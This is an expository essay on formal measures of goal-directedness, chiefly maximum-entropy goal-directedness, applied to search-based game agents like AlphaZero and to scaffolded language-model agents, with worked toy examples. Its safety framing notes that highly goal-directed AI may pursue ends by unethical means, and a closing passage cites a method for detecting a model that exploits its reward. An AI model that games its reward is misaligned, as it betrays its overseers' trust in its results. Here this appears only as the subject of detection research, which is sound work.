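# Formal measures of goal-directedness applied to game agents and language models

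## Goal-directedness and the two kinds of system compared

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. A chess program that keeps finding winning moves is strongly directed towards winning, while one that picks legal moves at random is not directed towards it at all. Philosophers and psychologists have long used the idea informally, and over the past decade AI researchers have tried to make it computable, partly for safety reasons. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that systems which competently pursue goals can behave badly in conditions their designers did not foresee. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for AI systems using unethical means to reach a longer-term end in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

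Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, which do not always agree, and applied them to very different systems. A search-based game agent chooses moves by looking ahead through a model of the game, usually guided by a trained network. A prompted language-model agent is a language model that receives a task in text, with surrounding software that turns its outputs into actions. The game agent's goal is hardly in doubt, since its builders specified what counts as winning. This makes it useful for checking a measure, because a low score for a strong chess program's goal-directedness toward winning is a reason to doubt the measure.

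### The intentional stance

Most of the measures start from Daniel Dennett's account of when it makes sense to attribute goals to a thing. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knows the program can work through its instructions to find its next move, which Dennett calls the design stance. In principle, the opponent could also trace the electrical energy through the hardware until the move is printed (the physical stance). Neither method was practical against the best machines of 1971, so the opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance, in which one ascribes information and goals to a system and predicts that it will do whatever is reasonable given them.

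Such a prediction can fail because the machine lacks information that the opponent ascribed to it, because the goals do not single out one best move, or because the design has a weakness. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He does not claim that the machine really has them. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and a player may always refuse to take the intentional stance toward the machine and "accept its checkmates".

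Taken that loosely, the definition covers everything. Dennett (1981) raises this difficulty in *True Believers* with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett rules the lectern out because the prediction adds nothing, since everybody already knew what it would do and chose the belief and desire to fit. A numerical measure must therefore score predictive success against a baseline, and the measures differ a good deal in the baseline they use.

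The same essay gives reasons to measure goal-directedness with a number. Taking the intentional stance rarely lets one predict a single chess move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. One can write such a prediction as a set of probabilities, so its success is a matter of degree. Dennett also holds that although a person can choose whether to adopt the stance, how well it would work is an objective fact. Otherwise, a score would describe the observer at least as much as the system.

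A researcher who has a program's code, network weights and random seed can rerun it and predict every move exactly without mentioning goals, which complicates the case for ascribing goals to software. Dennett answered a version of this objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick, about Martians whose physics is so good that they predict human beings without ascribing any beliefs to them. He replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They would foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker uses to order shares, but would not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The formal measures are in effect consistent with Dennett's reply, because they compare the goal hypothesis with something simple, such as random choice, rather than with the best prediction anyone could make.

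*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explicitly builds on Dennett. Its score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences, and they offer this as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. They look beyond observed behaviour because a system can succeed by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Everitt and colleagues move further from prediction by measuring how much of its ability a system uses on a task, so a weak system that does its best can count as fully goal-directed.

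### The two-square task and some vocabulary

All of these measures can be compared on the two-square task, an invented example with invented numbers. A system stands between two squares, and the goal is equally likely to be in either one. The system sees where the goal is, then moves once, left or right. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it. A search player always moves to the goal, while a language model does so with probability 0.8, whichever square the goal is in. The set-up follows an example from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8.

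A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to the actions it takes. The language model's policy here is to go toward the goal with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2, whether the goal is on the left or the right. A policy doesn't specify how the system arrives at its action, so the concept applies to both a tree search and a language model.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a supposed goal favours it. In the two-square task, the natural candidate is the pay-off, but this is still a hypothesis about the system. A rival utility function might give 1 for ending in the left square wherever the goal lies, and one could test it against the same behaviour. A policy's expected utility is the average utility it achieves. With the pay-off as the utility function, this is 1 for the search player, 0.8 for the language model,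 and 0.5 for a player who tosses a coin. These averages are not yet scores of goal-directedness.

Most games last longer than one move, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A modeller specifies the states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward at each step. The sum of the rewards is the return. The two-square task is an MDP with a single decision. Choosing the state can take some care. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models three puzzle games as MDPs for language models to play. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the state is the whole board. Minesweeper hides its mines, so the state is the revealed board together with the constraints it places on the hidden squares.

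A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The two-square task has three variables: the goal's side S, the move D and the pay-off T. Arrows run from S to D, from S to T and from D to T. If one labels D a decision, T a utility and S a chance event, the graph becomes a causal influence diagram. An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside in order to see what else changes, and this is different from watching. Whenever the search player goes left of its own accord it reaches the goal, because it goes left only when the goal is there. If an experimenter forces it left on every round, it reaches the goal half the time. In symbols,

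P(T = 1 | D = left) = 1, but P(T = 1 | do(D = left)) = 1/2,

where "do" marks the intervention. The experimenter could also change a rule, for instance by making the wrong square pay, and then check whether the system's policy changes once it has had a chance to learn of the swap.

### How a search-based game agent picks a move

The standard example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Its neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a single value that estimates the expected result, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

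A Monte-Carlo tree search then uses both. It simulates many lines of play from the current position and keeps a tree of the positions they reach. At each position, a simulation favours moves with a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the averages of the moves that led there. Promising moves collect most of the visits, and AlphaZero chooses its move based on the visit counts at the root of the tree. In training, it ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

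During training the program drew its move at random in proportion to those counts, and in evaluation matches it took the most visited move. Suppose that in the two-square task 780 of 800 simulations went to the goal's square. The program would then reach the goal with probability 0.975 under the training rule and with certainty under the evaluation rule. A measure that works from action probabilities would therefore receive two different policies from the same network and search. The search player of the two-square task corresponds to the evaluation rule.

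AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to generate each next position and score the finished ones. Its successor, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained one function to turn observations into a hidden state, another to produce the next hidden state and reward for a candidate move, and a third to supply the prior and the value. The hidden state has to yield good predictions of moves, values and rewards, but it doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, so a search agent's look-ahead need not use states that a person could read as game positions. In the Atari video games, the trained program also played well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move to the network alone. The network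 alone and the network with 800 simulations are therefore both working players, with different policies.

### How a prompted language-model agent picks an action

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. To play a game, the model needs a scaffold, or harness. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe the scaffold as a loop that formats the prompt, passes on the model's tool calls, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In the block-stacking tasks of Everitt and colleagues, the model reads its instructions, reasons freely in text and writes its next action between tags, and the environment replies with an update. Wang and colleagues use a similar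 loop, with one action per turn, until the model solves the puzzle, makes an illegal move or runs out of turns.

Small decisions in the scaffold can change the policy. The harness in *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for language models, executes only the final action tag, even if the model discussed other moves first, and has the model update its written memory in a separate turn. *Witness* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, lets the model send up to 16 actions at once. If the model returns none, the harness plays one random action, which counts towards the 300-action budget for each level.

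Carried over to the two-square task, a random fallback of this kind has a curious effect. If the model gives no usable answer in a fraction q of rounds, and otherwise finds the goal with probability r, the combined system finds it with probability

(1 − q) · r + q / 2.

A model that is always right when it answers, but fails to answer in 40% of rounds, scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A model that answers every time and errs in one round out of five gets the same score, and nobody could tell the two apart from their moves alone.

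Ríos-García and colleagues tested how much scaffolds matter in practice by running three models in two scaffolds on scientific tasks, for more than 25,000 runs in all. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured success rather than goal-directedness, and both scaffolds were common designs, so the result does not cover something like a random fallback.

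The language model also has no equivalent of AlphaZero's visit counts. The probability that it goes left is the total probability of all the texts that the scaffold would parse as "left", and there are far too many of these to list. In practice, researchers estimate this probability by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the model goes left.

### Requirements for a like-for-like comparison

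Comparing a game program's score with a language model's requires the same environment, set of actions, candidate goal, unit, and method of drawing a boundary around each system. Researchers can stipulate all five in an invented task, but whether real systems can meet these requirements is disputed.

The environment must have the same states and the same rules for moving between them for both systems. The format may differ if it carries the same information. AlphaZero's network receives the last eight positions and a count of repetitions, which a chess prompt showing only the current board leaves out. Shared environments exist. Wang and colleagues built solvers for their three games, including a search program for Sokoban. These solvers can start from any state the language model reaches and work out how many steps remain.

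It is hard to give both kinds of system the same set of actions. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, whereas a language model can name an illegal move or no move at all. *AutoHarness* (2026) has one chess prompt that lists the valid moves and another that omits the list, so the two prompts pose slightly different problems. The number of options also affects any measure that uses random choice as its baseline. In the two-square task, a random player reaches the goal half the time, or a third of the time if "no valid answer" counts as a third option.

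Both systems also need to be scored against the same utility function. AlphaZero's training supplies one based on wins, draws and losses, while a language model's goal usually has to come from its prompt. Slight differences in how the goal is worded can change the score. For example, a player who solves a Sokoban level by a long detour does perfectly if the goal is to solve it, but poorly if the goal is to solve it in the fewest moves.

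MEG is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (a fair choice between two options carries 0.69 nats). Everitt and colleagues' score is a ratio, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of the system's abilities, and Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. These results cannot be converted into one another. Even in the same unit, a total over a whole game is not comparable with an average per move.

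The boundary is the least obvious of the five. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater begins to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known of the change. By the same reasoning, they class a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A game program could likewise mean the network, the network with its search, or both with the training run, and a language-model agent could mean the model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole history of its training. Ríos-García and colleagues put the scaffold inside the agent and the tools in the environment. This convention is sensible for their purposes, but it puts a chess engine that a language model calls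 as a tool outside the agent, while the search that does the same work for AlphaZero is inside.

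## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness and how it is computed

MEG is computed from a causal model of the situation, the system's policy and a guess at its goal, and is measured in nats. MacDermott and colleagues start from an ordinary causal graph, in which no variable is labelled as a decision or a utility. The analyst marks one or more variables as decisions and one or more as targets, then adds a utility that depends on the targets. In the two-square task, the decision is the move D and the target is the pay-off T. These labels are the analyst's choice, since the graph would look the same if the system were indifferent to the pay-off.

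### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function alone predicts little about an imperfect player. If the analyst assumed that the language model pursues the pay-off perfectly, every move away from the goal would have probability zero, and a single such move would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each achievable expected utility, they take the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. A policy's entropy is the average of −log π(d | s) over its choices, where π(d | s) is the probability of action d in state s. It is high when the choices are hard to predict, and zero when the policy always does the same thing in the same state.

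In the two-square task, a policy can have any expected utility between 0 and 1, and many policies have an expected utility of 0.8. One reaches the goal with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. Another always reaches the goal when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second 0.34, so the first is used to represent an expected utility of 0.8. The second has a bias to the left that the pay-off does not explain.

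This choice follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more than the known facts require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, from game theory. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the facts, predicting the highest-entropy distribution minimizes expected loss.

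### The formula and the two-square scores

Let Π_U be the set of highest-entropy policies for a utility function U, one for each attainable expected utility. The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ].

Here Pa_D is what the system observes when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options it has. The first logarithm is the log-probability that a model policy π′ assigns to the system's move, and the second is the log-probability of the same move under random guessing. E_π averages the difference over the system's behaviour, the sum runs over all its decisions, and the maximum selects the level of competence at which π′ best predicts the system's moves.

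For the language model, the best predictor goes to the goal with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. A predictor that went to the goal with probability 0.9 would do worse, at −0.54, because it gives too little probability to the misses. Random guessing yields log ½ = −0.69, so the language model scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. The search player always goes to the goal, and so does its best predictor, which therefore has an average log-probability of 0. The search player scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues obtain the same two figures for their mouse.

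One can also read the score as evidence for the goal hypothesis over random choice. Each round played by the search player is twice as probable under the goal hypothesis, so ten rounds are 1,024 times as probable. For the language model, the typical factor is only 1.21 per round, or about 7 after ten rounds.

An analyst who has only records of play can average over the recorded rounds instead of over the policy. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased and consistent. It is unbiased for any one predictor, but the analyst picks the best predictor using the same records, which pushes the result up in small samples. For example, a player that tosses a coin has a true score of 0, but if it happens to reach the goal in 7 rounds out of 10, the estimate is 0.08 nats per round. The error shrinks with more recorded rounds.

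### Soft-optimal policies and the gradient algorithm

In an MDP there is no need to examine a separate policy for every attainable utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove that exactly one policy has the highest entropy at each level, and that all of these policies have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · Q_β(d | s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_β(d′ | s)).

The soft-optimal policy chooses an action d in state s based on the action's value, Q_β(d | s), and a rationality parameter, β. At β = 0, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses better actions more often, and in the limit it takes only the best ones. When β is negative, it favours worse actions.

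In the two-square task, the value is 1 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving away, so the soft-optimal player reaches the goal with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). This equals 0.8 when β = log 4, about 1.39. The mouse receives +1 for the cheese and −1 for missing it. The gap between its two outcomes is twice as wide, so its best β is half as large (log 2, about 0.69) and produces the same policy. The score is 0.19 in both cases.

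When there are several decisions, the value of an action includes what can follow it. The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, where Q_β is simply the expected utility of each action. At each earlier step t it computes

Q_β,t(d | s) = E [ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_β,t+1(d′ | s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state. For large positive β, the logarithm of the sum is close to the value of the best next action. It also adds a little for every other good action available there. Suppose a player first picks one of two doors. Behind door A, either of two moves pays 1. Behind door B, one move pays 1 and the other pays nothing. A perfect player gets 1 through either door, but as β grows the soft-optimal policy still takes door A two times out of three, because two of the three winning routes lie behind it.

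The entropy here is *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness of the system's choices, given the information available at each one. Gleave and Toyer explain that when the environment is random, the ordinary entropy of a whole sequence of states and actions also includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

Only β remains to be found. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, and its slope at any β is

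E_π[U] − E_π_β[U],

the average utility that the system achieves minus the average utility that the soft-optimal policy achieves. The algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy, compares the two averages, moves β by the difference times a fixed step size, and repeats. For the language model, starting from β = 0, the first difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 1, β becomes 0.3, the soft-optimal player now reaches the goal 57% of the time, and the next difference is 0.23. The process settles at log 4, where both averages are 0.8. For the search player the difference never reaches zero and β grows without end, but the score still approaches 0.69.

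### How it differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Most of these techniques come from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which researchers infer a reward function from demonstrations of a task, such as records of people driving. IRL identifies which goal a system pursues, whereas MEG measures the extent to which the system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all. In the maximum-causal-entropy form of IRL, the researcher lists some features of states and actions, and the method finds the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature. The calculation also gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the reward. MacDermott and colleagues replace the many feature constraints with a single constraint on expected utility, which lets the utility function take any form.

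Fitting β afresh for each utility function keeps the result from depending on the units of utility. Putting a known utility function straight into the IRL formula would amount to fixing β at 1. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log-probability would then be −0.13 with pay-offs of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with both doubled, so the same mouse would count as more goal-directed towards twice the utility than towards the utility itself.

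Gleave and Toyer note that many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour, and that some of them differ only in states the demonstrator never visited. Ties between utility functions don't change the MEG score, but they do mean that the best-scoring utility function is not necessarily the system's goal.

### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with a · U + b, for any b and any a other than zero, leaves the score unchanged. The two functions rank policies in the same or exactly reversed order, so they produce the same set of highest-entropy policies. Because a may be negative, a policy that systematically minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. A player that moves away from the goal with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with β = −log 4. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects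 how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and add that anyone who disagrees can multiply the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random choice. The sign seems worth keeping for safety work, since a system that reliably avoids a target and one that reliably hits it call for different responses.

The score lies between zero and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the upper limit when it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The limit grows with the number of decisions and the number of options, so the search player would score 6.9 nats over ten rounds of the two-square task.

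A system also scores zero for any utility it cannot affect, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the maximum-entropy policy is no better than random choice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question the significance of this result using the example of the mouse in a maze with no cheese. They point out that zero is then the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but zero seems the right score for all of them, and it would mislead only someone who divided it by its maximum.

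In their harder case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's moves are causally connected to its fate, so they suspect the result depends on how one formalises "affecting" a utility. Under the definition, however, if every move leads to the same utility, only one expected utility is attainable, so the score is again zero.

### When the goal is unknown

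An analyst often suspects that a system is pursuing something without knowing what. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unidentified way. For such cases, they define the score for a class of utility functions as the highest score of any function in the class. If the analyst names only target variables, the class contains every utility function of those variables. For the mouse and the cheese, there are in effect three: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or both are equal. The first two differ only in sign, so they score the same, and the third scores zero.

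The target variables have to include everything the goal refers to. Suppose a system is told on each round to go to one of two squares, chosen at random, and always does. If the target is only the square where the system ends up, the score is zero, because it ends up on each square half the time and no fixed preference between the squares predicts its choices better than chance. If the target also includes the instruction, the score is 0.69.

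The paper's theorem on pseudo-terminal goals concerns chains of effects. Suppose that reaching the goal square usually rings a bell, and that the system's move influences the bell only through the pay-off. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards the pay-off as towards the bell. For any utility function of the bell, taking its expected value given each pay-off produces a utility function of the pay-off that gives each policy the same expected utility as the original. The pay-off can therefore predict the system's moves at least as well as the bell can. This means an analyst need not trace effects arbitrarily far ahead. If tomorrow's state carries all of the system's influence on next week's state, a system that is goal-directed towards next week's state must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's.

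To compute the unknown-utility score, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β. Accuracy can have many peaks as the weights vary, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Larger problems would also require estimating the values and expected utilities by sampling, which would make the bound itself approximate.

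### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind carries it one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each state, and averaged several runs from different random starting weights.

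Their first experiment varied how well the agent played. Each policy took the optimal action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it acted at random. The scores, in nats for a whole episode, were:

| Share of random actions (ε) | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
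| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both columns fall almost to zero as the play becomes random, as they should. In the second experiment every policy was optimal, but for a different reward function each time. The goal region covered one, two, three or four squares along the top row and the back column, so the task became easier as the region grew:

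| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score drops by more than half between one goal square and three, then rises at four, although all four policies are optimal. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward function, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. For example, in a three-square task where A and B are rewarded and C is not, a player who always goes to A scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 nats towards the reward, but log 3 = 1.10 nats towards ending up in A. Similarly, in CliffWorld, the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares even when there were four, and the network could find a narrower utility function that covered only those.

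The tables also show that the algorithm gives only a lower bound. The true reward depends only on the state, so the network should be able to approximate it closely. The unknown-utility score for one goal square should therefore be at least about 37.8, but the algorithm averaged 34.3.

The score falls from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 when 10% of actions are random, much more steeply than one might expect, assuming that the first experiment used the one-square goal. The likely cause is that the measure models agents as soft-optimal policies, which make serious mistakes far less often than minor ones, whereas an agent's random actions are as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else. The algorithm fits β by matching average utility, so a few falls from the cliff force β down, and the fitted model then acts more randomly everywhere and predicts the agent's good moves badly.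 When the utility is not specified in advance, the network can learn one that penalises falls less, which would explain the much higher score of 26.1. The known-utility score therefore depends on the pattern of a system's errors as well as their number, and a strong player that sometimes acts at random can score close to zero.

### Limits

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function always rewards what it does. For this reason, they would not score a language model against the text it outputs. A system may also strongly pursue something that nobody thought to measure. The lopsided player described earlier scores 0.19 towards the pay-off, since it reaches the goal 80% of the time. If the target also includes the goal's side, the score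 rises to 0.36, because a utility function can then favour success on the left over success on the right. Dividing the same variable into coarser or finer categories can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that adding a condition to a goal often leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so behaviour may not show whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, or whether it wants the cheese now or later. This is a sound objection to inferring a particular goal from a high score. It is a weaker objection to the score itself, which is a definite number once the analyst has fixed the variables, the environment and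 the policy. The score is still relative to the choice of variables, and the two papers largely agree on this.

The score also reflects only the states that the system visits. Two policies that differ only in the first state can receive very different scores if the first move takes only one of them to a region where its choices matter. A utility function that predicts well in familiar conditions may also fail in new ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under interventions could separate its true goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

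The algorithm needs no explicit causal graph, but records of behaviour are not enough. It must also run other policies in the environment, because the soft-optimal policy depends on what would have followed from moves the system never made. The calculation may still be intractable when there are many states, and the published experiments were small enough to run on a laptop. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a score that takes less computation. It is the probability of getting a policy by sampling policies that are near-optimal for random rewards, divided by the probability of getting it by sampling policies at random.

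MEG is harder to apply when other agents are present, because its causal influence diagrams describe one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the maze that competes for the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's decision rule. The known methods for solving such problems require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the opponent's policy and treating it as part of the environment, but the score then holds only against that opponent.

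## Computing the maximum-entropy score for game programs and for language models

The published MEG scores come from grids so small that MacDermott and colleagues could write out the policy as a table covering every square. Nobody has such a table for a chess program or a language model. To score either one, an analyst needs the system's policy, the set of actions it chooses from, a utility function, and enough access to the environment to work out how well other policies would do. For a game program, the policy and the utility function are easy to get, but the game is usually too large for the calculation. A language model can play a game small enough to solve, but its policy and even its set of actions depend on how the analyst runs the experiment.

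### The game program's policy

AlphaZero can choose moves in proportion to their visit counts or always take the most visited move, and the two policies get different scores. When 780 of 800 simulations in the two-square task go to the goal's square, the proportional policy scores 0.58 nats and the greedy policy scores 0.69.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts represent. They showed that AlphaZero's rule for choosing which move to explore next pushes the counts towards the distribution y that maximises

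q · y − λ_N · KL(π_θ, y).

The vector q lists the average value that the search has found for each move, and π_θ is the network's prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so the second term penalises visit distributions that differ from the prior. The weight of this term is λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of moves and c is a constant. For large N, the weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the search values matter more as N grows.

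A soft-optimal policy solves a similar problem. For a single decision, it maximises q · y plus 1/β times the entropy of y, so 1/λ_N acts much like β. But a soft-optimal policy gives move a a probability proportional to exp(β · q(a)), while the visit share approaches λ_N · π_θ(a) / (α − q(a)), where α makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose all moves have equal priors and a poor move gets 1% as many visits as the best one. A move whose value is twice as far below the best still gets about 0.5% as many. Under a soft-optimal policy, the same doubling would lower the ratio from 1% to 0.01%. When the poor moves differ in quality, no single β can fit the visit counts, so the program's score falls for the same reason as that of the CliffWorld agents that sometimes acted at random.

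The counts also depend on how long the search runs. In the two-square task with equal priors, c = 1, and search values of 1 for the goal's square and 0 for the other, the formula puts about 6% of visits on the wrong square after 50 simulations and 1.7% after 800. The proportional policy therefore scores 0.46 nats after 50 simulations and 0.61 after 800, although the search ranks the squares correctly both times. The greedy policy scores 0.69 in both cases. Grill and colleagues also note that when a search discovers a strong move late, the counts may need many more simulations to reflect it. It therefore seems better to score the moves a program plays in matches, and to treat the visit counts as a record of how the search distributed its simulations.

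### The opponent and the size of the game

Chess is an MDP only after the analyst fixes the opponent's policy, and that choice affects the score. Many moves win against a weak opponent, so winning is little evidence of a goal. Many moves may also have equal value against a perfect opponent. Silver and colleagues mention the belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If that is right, all opening moves that keep the draw are equally good against such an opponent, and a player's choice among them adds nothing to its score.

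In matching pennies, the extreme case, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses a side at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent equally well off showing either side. Every policy has the same expected utility against an equilibrium opponent, so every policy scores zero.

The rules of chess and Go are exact, and an analyst can simulate any policy in them, but soft value iteration needs a value for every position that the player could reach. In chess, with 35 legal moves per turn and an opponent that always gives the same reply to the same position, a player has about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ ways to play its next ten moves. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish, the engine it played against, searched 70 million. AlphaZero would need more than 1,000 years to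 visit the end of each line once, and Stockfish more than one year. Many lines lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but most games last much longer than ten moves. Sampling doesn't easily solve the problem, because at a high β the soft value of a position depends mainly on its few best continuations, which a random sample will usually miss.

### Engine evaluations as a substitute

An analyst could instead have a strong engine evaluate each legal move, use these evaluations as the action values, and fit β as before. This takes only about 35 evaluations per position, but the score then measures agreement with the engine. Suppose a player faces 100 positions with two moves each. The engine rates the wrong move higher in ten of them, and the gap between its two ratings is the same in all 100. A perfect player agrees with the engine 90 times and scores 0.37 nats per move, while a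 copy of the engine scores 0.69.

This could easily happen with real programs. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish. If an analyst used Stockfish's evaluations to score AlphaZero's moves in those games, every disagreement between the two programs would tend to lower AlphaZero's score, even when AlphaZero's move helped it win.

Using a program's own search values would be circular, because those values guided the visits that selected the move. Any program that follows its search would score close to the maximum, even if its network had learned almost nothing about chess.

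Engine evaluations also assume strong play after the move, whereas MEG's soft values assume that the player keeps playing at the same β. For example, an engine would give a high rating to a sacrifice that wins only if the next five moves are exact. That sacrifice is a bad choice for a player who will probably make a mistake, so a weak language model that sensibly avoided it would get a lower score. Replacing soft values with engine evaluations is easiest to defend when the engine is much stronger than every player it is used on, because most disagreements are then mistakes by the player. That may be true for a weak language model but not for AlphaZero, so the two scores would contain different errors.

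### Tokens and parsed actions

One could treat each token a language model outputs as a decision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the highest possible score is 11.5 nats per token, or 11,500 nats for a 1,000-token answer that contains a single move on a grid. The state would be all the text so far, so there are far too many states for soft value iteration. *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning reward functions from language-model reasoning, has the same problem, because maximum-entropy IRL needs a normalising sum over all states and actions. *rePIRL* therefore trains a policy model along with the reward function and estimates the sum from that model's samples.

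Random choice is also a poor baseline for text, because uniformly random tokens are gibberish and almost any fluent sentence is far from that. *IR³* (2026), which uses IRL to detect when a model has learned to exploit its reward, replaces random choice with a baseline language model. Its formula multiplies the baseline's probability for a response by the exponential of a learned reward, so the reward describes how training on human feedback changed the model. An MEG score with this baseline would measure the goal-directedness that training added. A fair comparison would need a similar baseline for the game program, such as its network before training.

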